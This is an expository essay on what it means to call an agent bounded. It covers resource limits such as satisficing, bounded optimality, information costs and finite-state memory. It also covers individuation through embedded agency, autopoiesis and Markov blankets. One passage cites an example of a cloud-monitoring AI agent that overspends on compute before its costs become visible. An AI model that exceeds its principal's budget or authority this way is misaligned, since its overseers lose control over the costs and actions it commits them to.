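# Two senses of a bounded agent: limited resources and a boundary of its own

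## What can it mean to call an agent bounded?

In artificial intelligence and related philosophy, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. When writers in these fields call an agent "bounded", they usually mean that it has limited time, memory, computing power or information with which to choose what to do. The word also has an ordinary spatial meaning. A bounded field has an edge, with some ground inside it and some outside. Most familiar agents are bounded in both ways. A person, for example, has only a few seconds to answer a question in conversation, and has a skin that separates their body from its surroundings.

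An agent can be called bounded in two senses. It is *resource-bounded* if it has limited computation, time, memory or information. It is *individuated* if it is distinct from its surroundings, so that there is a fact, or at least a workable rule, about what is inside it and what is outside. Pairing these senses is an analysis of how people use the word "bounded". No established literature treats them as a pair, although a few texts come close, so any conclusion that relies on the pairing needs its own argument.

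### Agents, environments and interfaces

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define agents and environments with very few assumptions. Their *interface* is a pair of finite sets, the actions A and the observations O. Each set has at least two members, because a channel with only one possible symbol could carry no information. An *action* is a signal that the agent sends, and an *observation* is a signal that it receives. The agent and environment take turns sending signals, and a *history* is the record of their exchange up to some moment. An *agent* is a rule that takes any history ending in an observation and assigns a probability to each possible action. An *environment* is a rule that takes any history ending in an action and assigns a probability to each possible observation.

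For a chess program that plays Black, the observations are White's moves, the actions are the program's replies, and the environment is everything that determines what White plays next. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of the environments in which researchers train systems by reward, lists motor torques, API calls (requests from one program to another) and generated language tokens as actions that other agents take. A language model that outputs a fragment of a word can therefore be acting in the same formal sense as a robot that moves its arm.

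*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that what counts as the environment depends on the agent, and that one agent's environment may contain many other agents as well as wind and gravity. If two chess programs play each other, each is part of the other's environment. Abel and colleagues also point out that their definitions are symmetric. If the sets of actions and observations are swapped, every agent becomes an environment and every environment an agent. The definitions specify where the two sides exchange symbols, but they don't give either side a position in space or mark either as the enclosed one.

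These definitions are so permissive that a music box would count as an agent, since they allow actions that don't depend on input. Abel and colleagues speculatively suggest a stricter test, under which an input-output system is an agent if and only if its observations can influence its actions and its actions can influence its later observations. The music box fails this test because nothing it receives changes the tune.

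### A clear case of each sense

A chess program with one second per move is resource-bounded. Modern engines communicate entirely by text commands through their standard input and output, following the standard in the *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (2006). *Stockfish CLI*, a short guide to running the engine Stockfish from the command line, gives an example. After White advances the king's pawn two squares, the user types "go movetime 1000", which allows Stockfish one second (1,000 milliseconds), and it returns the move c7c5 for Black.

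One second is very little time to choose a chess move. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper, the first on computer chess, described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation to its end. The tree of continuations is finite, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no real computer could finish the search. *Unbounded analysis*, a wiki page on method in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), uses this program as its central example. Shannon also considered programs that search a smaller tree and score the unfinished positions, for instance by counting the pieces on each side. An engine with one second must do something similar. One can draw the engine's boundary around its executable file, the running process or the whole computer, but this choice does not change the time limit.

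A living cell is individuated. Its plasma membrane marks its boundary and separates its contents from the environment, as an Oxford University Press overview of a cell biology chapter explains. The membrane is a double layer of phospholipids that most water-soluble molecules cannot cross. Some proteins in it control which ions and molecules pass, and others sense signals from outside. The cell has this boundary however well or badly it responds to those signals, so even a bacterium that swims away from food has an inside and an outside. Few agents have a boundary as easy to identify as a membrane, so the formal criteria for what makes something a distinct unit need separate treatment.

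*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) uses both senses. Its "bounded agent" has a finite set of internal states, a rule for choosing actions, and a fixed filter that determines which of the available signals reach the agent. This agent is bounded in the resource sense because its memory is finite and its input is narrow. The "agent boundary" is the line between the agent's internal memory and the world. In one experiment, simple learning programs had to find a goal in a simulated 13-by-13 grid. A program with 16 adjustable weights per action, which could see the shortest path marked on the ground, collected more reward than a program of the same design with 64 weights per action and no marked path. The researchers conclude that the smaller program used its surroundings as memory. But the marked path could also have helped just by showing the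 way, so the result is better evidence that surroundings can make up for missing internal capacity than that they did so by storing the past.

To make the comparison, Martin and colleagues had to count the weights as inside the agent and the path as outside it. They also assign the filter to the environment. In their example, a robot's camera is part of the environment, and the designer chooses it. One of the three components that characterise their bounded agent is therefore outside the agent's boundary. This is not a contradiction, but it is easy to miss when "bounded" can mean either having limited resources or having a boundary.

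### The Alignment Forum's definition, clause by clause

The Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI alignment, has a one-paragraph wiki entry on bounded agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, last edited it in March 2016, according to the copy titled *Bounded agent*. The entry begins by contrasting unbounded agents with bounded ones, which it describes as operating under "realistic conditions and resource constraints". Those are two ideas, since an agent can be unrealistic in ways that have nothing to do with its resources.

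The next clause allows bounded agents only realistic amounts of computing power, working memory and disk space, with the gloss that these must fit into one Hubble volume, a region of the universe many billions of light years across. This limit excludes infinite machines but very little that anyone could hope to build. The clause uses the volume to limit how much machinery an agent has, wherever that machinery is.

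Bounded agents also act in real time, so the world keeps changing while they deliberate. David Poole and Alan Mackworth make the same point in *Computational Limits*, a section of their AI textbook, where they note that there may be little use in spending ten minutes working out what would have been best ten minutes ago. They distinguish perfect rationality, which ignores limits on computational resources, from bounded rationality, in which an agent chooses the best action it can find within its limits of time, memory and numerical accuracy. (In another approach, bounded optimality, the goal is to find the best program that a given machine can run.) The entry then adds imperfect knowledge of the environment and noisy sensors, which are limits on information. Every clause so far concerns resources, and a reader could accept them all without a view on where an agent ends.

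The clause about action changes this. On the Alignment Forum's definition, bounded agents can act on the environment only through motor outputs. An output has to come out of something, so the clause presupposes an inside, an outside and a channel between them. It also fits poorly with the companion page, *Unbounded analysis*, which says that an *unbounded* agent is "Cartesian", meaning perfectly separated from its environment except for sensory inputs and motor outputs. The same feature thus counts as realistic on one page and unrealistic on the other.

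The two can be reconciled if the definition means only that a bounded agent cannot change the world by wishing and has to act on it by some means. But read literally, the clause is false of physical agents, because they also affect their surroundings in ways that are not motor outputs. A robot, for example, warms the room and wears down the floor. The world can also affect an agent by routes other than its sensors, as in the companion page's example of an agent that drops an anvil on its own head.

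The last clause says that the environment is bigger than the agent, and too big for the agent to simulate fully in a realistic time. "Bigger" can mean that the environment takes more information to describe than the agent can store, which could be true even if the environment were a separate computer in another building. It can also mean that the agent is smaller because it is part of the environment. The entry does not distinguish these meanings, though the first concerns only limited resources and the second also locates the agent inside the environment.

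*Unbounded analysis* comes closer than the definition to distinguishing resources from boundaries, but it divides them differently. It separates unlimited computing power from a list of other idealisations, which it labels "unrealism", and calls them "two importantly distinct kinds of unboundedness". The list includes perfect separation from the environment, but also perfect knowledge of the environment, the ability to simulate it in full, and a world that waits while the agent computes. Those last three remove limits on information, memory and time. The page therefore groups the agent's boundary with most of its limits and sets only computing power apart.

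### Three questions

Three questions can replace the one word:

- Is the agent limited?
- Does it have a definite interface?
- Is it located in the world it acts on?

An agent is resource-bounded if its resources are limited. To have a boundary of its own, an agent needs both a division between input and output and a location. The division alone is not enough, because an agent can have a sharp one without being anywhere in particular.

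Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he does not exist in the game, so nothing in it can alter his brain. Emmy is a robot inside the world she is trying to change, made of the same kinds of parts as everything else in it. They call agents like Alexei *dualistic*. Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment and that no computer could run. They call agents like Emmy *embedded*, because each is a part of the world it acts on and that world's processes run it. Emmy has a location in her world, but Demski and Garrabrant deny that she has well-defined channels of input and output like Alexei's screen and controller.

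"Embedded Agency" suggests caution about separating the question of limited resources too neatly from the question of boundaries. It describes an embedded agent as one that lacks well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts like those of the environment. The paper warns against treating these four features as a partition, because they are entangled. For instance, a world much larger than the agent might contain copies of it, in which case its channels would no longer be well defined. If two robots named Emmy run the same code and have had the same experiences, whether one should reason as though her decision controls both depends, according to the paper, on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". The warning is fair, but features that tend to occur together can still be different, and checking whether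 they are entangled requires examining each one separately.

The wiki that defines "bounded agent" also separates limits from location in its Alignment Forum page on the standard properties of agents. The page has one list for "boundedly rational" agents, which cannot evaluate every possible action, and another for "naturalistic" agents, which are embedded in a larger universe and made of the same material as the rest of it. It says a naturalistic agent's sensing, thinking and acting may be spread over space, time and several kinds of hardware, with no need for a small local robot body, so an agent can have a location without being compact. An agent is *spatially individuated* if its inside is a particular region of the world, and *contiguous* if that region is in one connected piece. A company's software that runs in two data centres could be spatially individuated without being contiguous.

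Conway's Game of Life is a convenient world in which to ask about location, because its physics fits in a few lines. The mathematician John Conway devised it in 1970. It has an infinite square grid of cells, each either live or dead, and every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each time step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and every other cell is dead. All cells change at once, and nobody intervenes after the starting pattern is set. The smallest pattern that travels is the glider, which has five live cells in a three-by-three block: one in the middle of the top row, one at the right of the middle row and three across the bottom. After one step, two of these cells have died and two others have come alive. After four steps, the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right.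 The pattern has moved across cells that stay in place. Gliders can also carry signals between larger patterns, and people have built working computers out of such patterns, so any program that a computer can run could in principle run on the grid.

An agent built in this way would be embedded by construction, because the rule of the grid would be the only thing running it. But that rule refers only to cells and their neighbours, so it doesn't determine which cells belong to a pattern, even one as simple as a glider, which need not be regarded as an agent. Workable definitions of the glider include its five live cells, the block of nine cells that contains them, and the block of twenty-five that also includes the surrounding ring of dead cells, where a stray live cell could destroy the pattern.

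## How does a theory of rational choice handle limited time, memory and information?

A theory of choice with limited resources can start with an agent that someone has already picked out, such as a person, a firm or a chess program, and address how that agent should choose when it cannot work everything out. It does not need a way to decide where an agent's boundary lies, such as which cells belong to a glider.

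Most mid-twentieth-century economic theory ignored limits on time, memory and information. Its "economic man" knew the relevant facts about his surroundings, had stable preferences and could calculate which action would satisfy them best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon set out to replace him with an agent that has only the information and computing capacity that people and other organisms actually have.

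### Settling for good enough

The classical theory requires an agent to know which outcomes each action could have, put a definite value on every outcome and rank all those values in a single order. To maximise expected value (the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities), the agent must also know the probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people do these calculations in choices of any complexity. He had little systematic evidence of what they do instead, and relied on what he called casual empiricism.

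Simon's main simplification was to let a payoff take only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The threshold between them is the *aspiration level*. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. In a 1956 sequel, Simon named this way of choosing *satisficing*.

An offer of $25,000 is better than one of $16,000, even if both are satisfactory, but Simon argued that a seller often can't compare the two because offers arrive one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller then has to choose an acceptance price for each day. In an appendix, Simon showed that the best acceptance price on any day equals the amount the seller can expect to get by refusing and choosing well from then on.

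Satisficing can cost a seller very little if the aspiration level is about right. Suppose a seller receives one offer a day of $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, all equally likely, and must accept the offer on the third day. That last offer averages $16,000, so on the second day the seller should refuse only $14,000. This gives an average of $16,667 from the second day onwards, so on the first day the seller should hold out for $18,000. The whole plan yields $17,111 on average. A seller who accepts anything above $15,000 on the first two days does almost as well, averaging $16,889. But with an aspiration level of $13,000, the seller would always take the first offer and average only $16,000.

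To calculate the best plan, the seller needs almost complete knowledge of how likely each offer is on each day. Simon's satisficing seller doesn't need this knowledge and instead starts with a high price, watches the offers, and raises or lowers the price accordingly. More generally, Simon suggested that aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. This adjustment also makes the search likely to end.

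He also tried the idea on chess. In two middle-game positions, he estimated that eight moves by each player could be played in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he could examine fewer than 100 lines. Two positions are a weak test, and the method works only if enough of the winning positions can be recognised as winning.

Simon later compared satisficing to natural selection. In a passage from his autobiography quoted in Collins's *Simon's Models of My Life*, he wrote that selection predicts only that survivors will be fitter than their losing competitors, not that they will be the best possible. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) developed a related view, on which bounded rationality is a fit between the structures of the mind and the environment. For example, the house seller's acceptance level of $15,000 does well with the offers above but would do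 badly in a town where half the buyers offer $30,000.

### From the best action to the best program

Satisficing describes a way of choosing, but it doesn't specify how well an agent with given limits could do. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian complained that Simon's work had produced no general prescription for this. One could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but the rest of the agent's design stayed the same. They compared four standards a designer might aim for.

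Under the classical standard, *perfect rationality*, an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, given what it has observed so far. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. No physical agent can meet this standard in an environment that is at all complex, because choosing an action takes time. AIXI is an extreme case that no computer can run.

*Calculative rationality* requires only that the agent eventually return the action that would have been right when it started deliberating. Shannon's exhaustive chess program meets this standard, but Russell and Subramanian remark that such a program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

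Under *metalevel rationality*, an agent chooses its computations as well as its actions. For each decision, it carries out the best available combination of the two, taking into account the time and other resources the computation uses. The statistician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality in 1971. A chess program with a time limit would examine exactly those positions that lead it to the best move it could find before time ran out. But working out which positions to examine also takes time, and can be harder than choosing the move.

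Russell and Subramanian prefer the standard of *bounded optimality*, which requires an agent to have the best program that its machine can run in its environment. The program may choose bad moves in some positions and waste time in others, as long as no other program for that machine would do better overall.

Russell and Subramanian optimise over programs because a designer directly controls only the program. A list of the best action for every possible sequence of observations is a mathematical function, and a computer might be able to calculate each entry, given enough time. But there may be no program that can produce the entries on a particular machine when the agent needs them. They call a function *feasible* for a machine if some program on the machine produces the right output at the right time. Feasible functions are a much smaller class than computable ones. In tournament chess,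 for example, a program that searches every line to its end would find the best move, but it would run out of time and lose.

Their definition needs three ingredients. Let M be a machine, L_M the set of programs that M can run, and E an environment. Running program l on M produces a stream of actions, those actions produce a history of the environment, and a utility function assigns that history a number. Call this number V(l, M, E). The bounded-optimal program is then

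l* = the l in L_M that maximises V(l, M, E).

If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, V is the average over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities. The maximum may not be unique.

If a machine can hold only finitely many programs, at least one of them meets this standard. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer with eight megabytes of program memory. That is about 67 million bits, so there are at most about 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs. Very few of them play legal chess, but one or more must have the best expected results under tournament conditions, though Russell and Subramanian could not yet say which.

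Bounded optimality removes the impossible demand on the agent, but it does so by transferring the search for the best program to the designer, whose own time and computing power the formula leaves out. It also makes the standard relative to the environment. A program that has memorised good replies to a single opponent could be bounded-optimal against that opponent even if it were hopeless against anyone else.

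### Sorting letters against the clock

For simpler machines, Russell and Subramanian could prove which program was best. Their example is an automated mail sorter, which reads the postal code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has to act before the next letter arrives, and the arrival time isn't known in advance.

The sorter has a set of recognition procedures. Each has a running time and a quality, which is the probability that it reads the code correctly. A program is a sequence of these procedures. When the next letter arrives, or when the sequence is finished, the sorter acts on the result of the highest-quality procedure it has completed. If it has completed none, it can send the letter to a reject bin.

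If the machine knew the deadline, the best program would be the most accurate procedure that could finish in time. When the deadline is uncertain, it can be better to run a quick procedure first, so that a result is ready if the deadline comes early. Suppose, slightly altering an example in the paper, that the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds. A quick procedure takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.3, a slow one takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and a letter that gets no result is worth nothing. The quick procedure finishes in time with probability 0.8, so running it alone is worth 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Running the slow one alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the machine runs the quick one and then the slow one, it has only the quick result between seconds 2 and 7 and the slow result after that, so the sequence is worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30.

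In the full simulation, the machine could choose from 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. The researchers assumed that accuracy rises steeply with running time at first and then levels off, with a one-second network reading about 59% of codes correctly and a five-second network about 99%. They compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network and with two rules of thumb, one choosing a network that would finish in time for 50% of letters and the other choosing one that would finish in time for 90%.

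The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence gained about 7% more utility per second than the single network, with no extra hardware. Making arrivals more irregular, while keeping the average gap at 20 seconds, had little effect on the best sequence and increased its lead over the single network. The simulation relies on an assumed accuracy curve, so the 7% is not a prediction about real post offices. But the simulation does show that the best use of a machine can differ from the obvious one even when the machine's task is very simple.

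### Is another second of thought worth it?

The mail sorter never decides how long to think, because its designer has already fixed the order of the procedures. Many agents do have to decide this as they go. Suppose an agent's best option so far is worth 10. One more second of thinking has a 0.3 chance of revealing an option worth 14 and otherwise reveals nothing new, and a second costs 1. Finding the better option would improve the agent's choice by 4. The expected net gain from thinking is

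0.3 × 4 − 1 = 0.2,

so the agent should think for another second. If a second costs 2, the expected net gain is −0.8, and the agent should stop and take the option worth 10. The break-even cost is 1.2.

Russell and Subramanian prove a general version for agents like the mail sorter. If each second that passes lowers utility by a fixed amount c, the best program consists of the single procedure with the highest value of q − ct, where q is its quality and t its running time. In the example, choosing at once has a quality of 10 and takes no time, while thinking for a second and then choosing has an average quality of 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.2. When c is 1, thinking scores 10.2 and choosing at once scores 10. They mention keeping a taxi waiting as a case where utility falls at a roughly constant rate. A constant rate is only an approximation, since nobody can go on losing utility at the same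 rate forever.

An agent that decides one second at a time whether to keep thinking can stop too soon. Suppose the first second of thinking never reveals anything by itself, but the next has a 0.6 chance of revealing the option worth 14. An agent that looks one second ahead expects to lose 1 and stops. An agent that considers both seconds together expects to gain 0.6 × 4 − 2 = 0.4 and continues. To avoid stopping too soon, the agent has to compare whole plans for thinking, and there are many more plans than next steps.

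Making these estimates also takes time. If the agent needs a fifth of a second to work out that the chance is 0.3 and the prize is 14, the delay loses it 0.2, its entire net gain. The agent could first ask whether the estimate is worth making, but answering that question also takes time, and so on without end. A designer can avoid this regress by choosing the agent's program. The program can include a rule such as "examine captures one move deeper than other moves", which the agent can follow without working out each time whether doing so is worthwhile. Whether the rule is good depends on its results over the agent's whole life.

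Modern AI agents face the same problem with more kinds of resources. A language model can generate a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and each token takes time and money. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes a resource *limit* from a resource *budget*. Under a limit, an operating system might allow a program one gigabyte of memory and terminate it if it tries to use more. The program does not evaluate whether its task justifies another gigabyte. An agent with a budget should reason about this, using more resources for a valuable goal and simplifying its approach when the budget runs low. Foster says a budget might cover money, deadlines, tokens and the risk of irreversible errors.

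Foster's example is an agent that monitors a company's cloud computing. When it notices an anomaly, it starts buying computing capacity and running diagnostic tools, and the cost becomes visible only after it has overspent. In the terms used above, the agent can improve its answer but has no good estimate of c. Foster argues for systems that predict such costs and intervene before the agent incurs them. His paper is a proposal and does not measure how well existing agents keep to a budget.

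### A price on information

An agent can be short of information about the state of the world as well as time. In a large family of models that economists call *rational inattention*, the agent may respond to the state as precisely as it likes, but greater precision means a larger deduction from its utility.

Let s be the state of the world, a the agent's action and U(s, a) the resulting utility. The agent chooses p(a|s), the probability of taking each action in each state. Its *mutual information* I(S; A) measures how much its actions depend on the state. This is zero if the agent behaves the same way in every state, and one bit if there are two equally likely states and the agent always responds to them with different actions. The agent maximises

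expected utility − λ I(S; A),

where λ is the price of a unit of information.

To find the solution, one sets the derivative with respect to each p(a|s) to zero, subject to the probabilities in each state adding up to one. For a given state, the quantity U(s, a) − λ log[p(a|s)/p(a)] must then be the same for every action that the agent uses. Here p(a) is how often the agent takes action a overall, averaged across states. Rearranging gives

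p(a|s) = p(a) exp(U(s, a)/λ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities in state s add up to one. Because p(a) is itself an average of the p(a|s), one has to solve for both together. A standard method is to guess p(a), calculate p(a|s), recalculate p(a) and repeat until the numbers settle.

The solution balances habit against response to the current state. The factor p(a) gives more weight to actions the agent usually takes, and the exponential gives more weight to actions that work well in the current state. If the penalty on information is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the best action for the state. If the penalty is very large, the agent does the same thing in every state.

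Suppose that rain and dry weather are equally likely, and that an agent gets 1 for making the right decision about an umbrella and 0 for making the wrong one. Let λ be 0.5 per nat of information (about 1.44 bits). The formula then gives a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, of deciding correctly. The agent uses about 0.33 nats, and subtracting λ times that amount from its expected payoff of 0.88 leaves about 0.72. After the same subtraction, it would get only 0.5 by ignoring the weather and 0.65 by learning it perfectly. With this λ, the agent therefore does best when it makes the wrong decision on about one day in eight. If the probability of rain were above 88%, it would do best to carry an umbrella every day and never check the weather.

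This model penalizes an agent for how closely its actions track the state, not for the computation needed to choose them. Suppose an agent sees a random thousand-digit number and has to report whether it is odd. A correct answer carries one bit of information about the number. Correctly reporting whether the number is prime carries far less than one bit, because only about one such number in 2,300 is prime, so the answer is nearly always no. The penalty is therefore lower for primality, even though testing a large number for primality takes far more computation than checking whether its last digit is odd. An agent that has plenty of information but computes slowly needs a different model.

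### Can any behaviour count as optimal?

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned ideas like these into a method for studying the human mind, called *resource-rational analysis*. The researcher starts with a problem that people solve, such as estimating a quantity, then proposes a set of algorithms that the mind could run and the amount of time and computation each would need. The researcher works out which algorithm best balances accuracy against the use of these resources, and compares its behaviour with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

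In anchoring, for example, people tend to give estimates that are too close to a number they have just seen. A resource-rational explanation is that they start from that number, adjust their estimate in steps, and stop when another step would not be worth the time and effort. On this account, stopping early is sensible even though it leaves the estimate biased toward the number.

Critics object that almost any behaviour can be called optimal under some assumed penalty for computation. In the extreme case, if the algorithm a person uses carries no penalty and every other algorithm carries an enormous one, the person's behaviour is optimal, however foolish it is. Bounded optimality has the same weakness. If a machine can run only one program, that program is the best one it can run, even if it is a chess program that loses every game.

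This could happen in the umbrella model, where being right 88% of the time is optimal if λ is 0.5, and being right 73% of the time is optimal if λ is 1. Any accuracy between 50% and 100% is optimal for some value of λ, so a researcher who observes one accuracy and then chooses λ to match it has explained nothing.

The reply is that an assumed cost must also predict behaviour that was not used to estimate it. Suppose the researcher estimates λ at 0.5 from a person who is right 88% of the time, and then doubles the reward for a correct decision. If λ stays the same, accuracy should rise to about 98%. If it rises only to 90%, the model is wrong about the cost, the reward or the person. The explanation of anchoring can be tested in the same way, since it predicts more bias when people are in a hurry and less when errors matter more. Independent measurements of reaction time or memory can constrain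 the costs further.

This answers the charge of emptiness only if researchers commit to a cost in advance. Revising the assumptions after a failed prediction is sound scientific practice if researchers then test the revised cost again, but otherwise it just protects the claim that people are optimal.

Simon had already raised a different objection in 1955. He observed that if payoffs and the cost of finding alternatives could be measured on one scale, there would be an optimal degree of persistence in a search. But he argued that an organism does not generally know these costs, which is why he thought simpler models of choice were worth having.

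An agent that learns from results can approach the best program without knowing the costs. Russell and Subramanian prove this for agents like the mail sorter. Suppose each procedure the agent has learned is at most 0.02 worse than the best one with the same running time, and its quality estimates are off by at most 0.01. Then, with high probability, the program it assembles from these procedures is within 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 of the bounded-optimal program. The theorem assumes that the running times and the pattern of deadlines are known. It supports the idea that experience could bring an organism close to an optimum it could never calculate. An outside observer still has to find out which costs the organism faced.

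### Memory as a number of states

A separate definition, from research on reinforcement learning, measures an agent by its memory. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, begin with agents as rules from histories to action probabilities, but no computer can store histories of unlimited length. A *bounded agent*, in their definition, is one that can produce its behaviour with four things:

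- a finite set S of internal states
- a starting state s₀
- an update rule u, which takes the current state, the latest action and the new observation, and returns the next state
- a policy π, which takes the current state and returns a probability for each action

The agent's size is the number of states in S. A state includes everything about the agent, including any weights that change as it learns. Each additional bit of memory doubles the size, so a kilobyte allows 2⁸¹⁹² states. Abel and colleagues say the definition covers every agent anyone had built at the time, except those that use random bits to update their state.

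Suppose an agent observes a 0 or a 1 at each step. If its action depends on whether it has seen an odd number of 1s, it needs only two states, even though every observation in its history matters. But if its action depends on whether it has seen more 1s than 0s, it needs to keep track of the difference between the two counts. That difference can grow without limit, so no finite number of states is enough and the agent is not bounded.

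Abel and colleagues use this measure to define when an agent has stopped learning. At any moment, there is a smallest number of states that would reproduce everything the agent might do from then on in its environment. The agent's behaviour has converged when this number can no longer fall. If an agent experiments for its first hundred steps and then repeats one action forever, a single state is enough to describe it from step 101.

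The number of states an agent has can also change what is reasonable for it to do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If players without resource limits play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Russell and Subramanian report a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are finite automata, machines with a finite set of states. An equilibrium in which these players mostly cooperate exists as long as the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. For very small automata, part of the reason is that a player with fewer states than there are rounds can't count down to the last round, so it can't plan to defect then.

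Size in this sense does not include time. The update rule may be a simple addition or a calculation that would take a year, and the definition treats both as a single step. A chess engine with one second per move and the same engine with an hour per move could have the same number of states.

### What the theories take as given

Russell and Subramanian describe an agent as "a physical entity that we wish to view" in terms of its perceptions and actions. On this account, whether something is an agent depends partly on the interests of whoever describes it. They see this looseness as an advantage because it lets people consider different boundaries between subsystems.

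Russell and Subramanian divide a physical agent into a machine M and a program l. The machine runs the program and connects it to the environment, and the designer may change only the program. The utility function belongs to neither the agent nor the environment. They express a deadline mainly through the utility function, as a difference between the value of acting before a certain time and the value of acting after it, rather than as a fact about the environment.

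Simon had noticed the same freedom in 1955. A model of choice separates what the agent controls from what it has to accept. If the second part is called the environment, he wrote, it "may lie, in part, within the skin of the biological organism". A runner choosing a route, for example, has to accept their own top speed just as they accept the distance. A limit on computing capacity can be fixed in the same way. The line between agent and environment in a theory of limited choice therefore need not follow the body's surface. In the later theory, for example, the machine M is part of the physical agent, but it is a fixed constraint on the program.

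Philip Agre and Ian Horswill, in *Lifeworld Analysis*, trace how this affected early AI. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon treated a person and an organisation as distinct, and argued that the organisation makes up for the person's limits. For example, division of labour means that nobody has to master every task, and fixed procedures save people from inventing their own. In later work on problem solving, Simon and Allen Newell defined the environment as a "task environment", the set of choices and outcomes that a problem presents to a particular solver. Two agents with different senses and abilities could then have different task environments even in the same room with the same goal.

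Agre and Horswill think this is a useful way to analyse a task, but they object that Newell and Simon also blurred agent and environment in their account of how the mind works, often leaving it unclear whether problem solving happens in the head or through interaction with the physical world. The difference hardly matters in chess, because a player can simulate a move mentally and be sure of its immediate result, but it matters a great deal for a robot that may drop the cup it tries to lift.

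The other theories require similar decisions at the start. Abel and colleagues fix the sets of actions and observations, then count the agent's states. To use the information-cost model, we have to specify which variable is the state of the world, which is the agent's action, and what λ is. A theory of how to use a budget may reasonably take the budget as given, but this means we cannot learn from these theories where an agent ends or who sets its limits.

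When an AI agent acts for someone else, the budget may not belong to the agent. Foster separates what an agent can do from what it has the authority to do. Authority usually comes from a *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, and Foster treats it as a relationship between the two rather than as part of the agent's internal state. For example, a principal might allow an agent to spend $50 on computing, and the agent might start a second agent to help. Even if both agents calculated the value of further thinking perfectly, they might still not know whether the second agent's spending counts towards the $50, because the principal has to decide that.

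## What makes something a distinct unit with an inside and an outside?

The usual model of an agent and its environment starts with a boundary already drawn between them. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that this gives the agent a "well defined contour" at the outset and leaves out the processes that form boundaries. Some tests for a boundary use only statistics, or only the effects of interfering with a system, and can identify units that lack a skin or membrane, the most obvious kind of boundary.

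### A membrane that the system makes for itself

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things are units because they make themselves. They called this *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that carry out those processes, and that sets itself apart from its surroundings as a unit in space. In a cell, enzymes build the phospholipids of the membrane and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting away, so if either fails, the other does too.

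A cell's enzymes help make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together, which is a reason to place the cell's boundary at the membrane. A plastic bag of the same enzymes also has an inside and an outside, but the enzymes don't make the plastic. A car factory lacks this circular relationship too, because it makes cars rather than its own walls and machines.

Maturana, Varela and Ricardo Uribe published a simple computer simulation of the idea in 1974. A catalyst particle on a grid turned substrate particles into links, which could join into a closed chain around the catalyst. Substrate could pass through the chain, but the links and the catalyst could not. When a link in the chain decayed, a new link made inside could fill the gap.

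Autopoiesis is a demanding test that some plausible units fail. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, suggest that a membrane may be one way a system holds together rather than what makes it an individual. A virus, for example, doesn't produce its own components, because it relies on its host cell's machinery to build its proteins. Yet it replicates, adapts and keeps an identity distinct from its host's. A robot with a factory-made casing also fails the test, though it's easy to tell where the robot ends.

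### Markov blankets

A *Markov blanket* separates an inside from an outside statistically. Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for reasoning about networks of uncertain variables. Let z be the variables inside, s the variables outside and b the variables in between. The condition, as *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) gives it, is

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) p(z | b).

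Once we know b, learning about the outside gives us no further information about the inside, and vice versa.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a household alarm. The alarm can be set off by a power surge or by movement, which a burglar or a cat can cause. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner when they hear it. Suppose that the alarm sounds on 10% of days, that Gloria phones on 80% of those days and John on 60%, and that neither phones otherwise. Both phone on 4.8% of all days, ten times as often as they would if their calls were unrelated. But on days when the alarm sounds, both phone 48% of the time, which is the rate expected if their calls on those days are independent (0.8 × 0.6). If the owner already knows that the alarm sounded, John's call doesn't help predict whether Gloria will phone. The alarm is therefore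 the whole Markov blanket of Gloria's call.

In networks like this one, where no chain of causes loops back on itself, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket of "movement" contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because, if the alarm sounded without a surge, movement is the more likely explanation.

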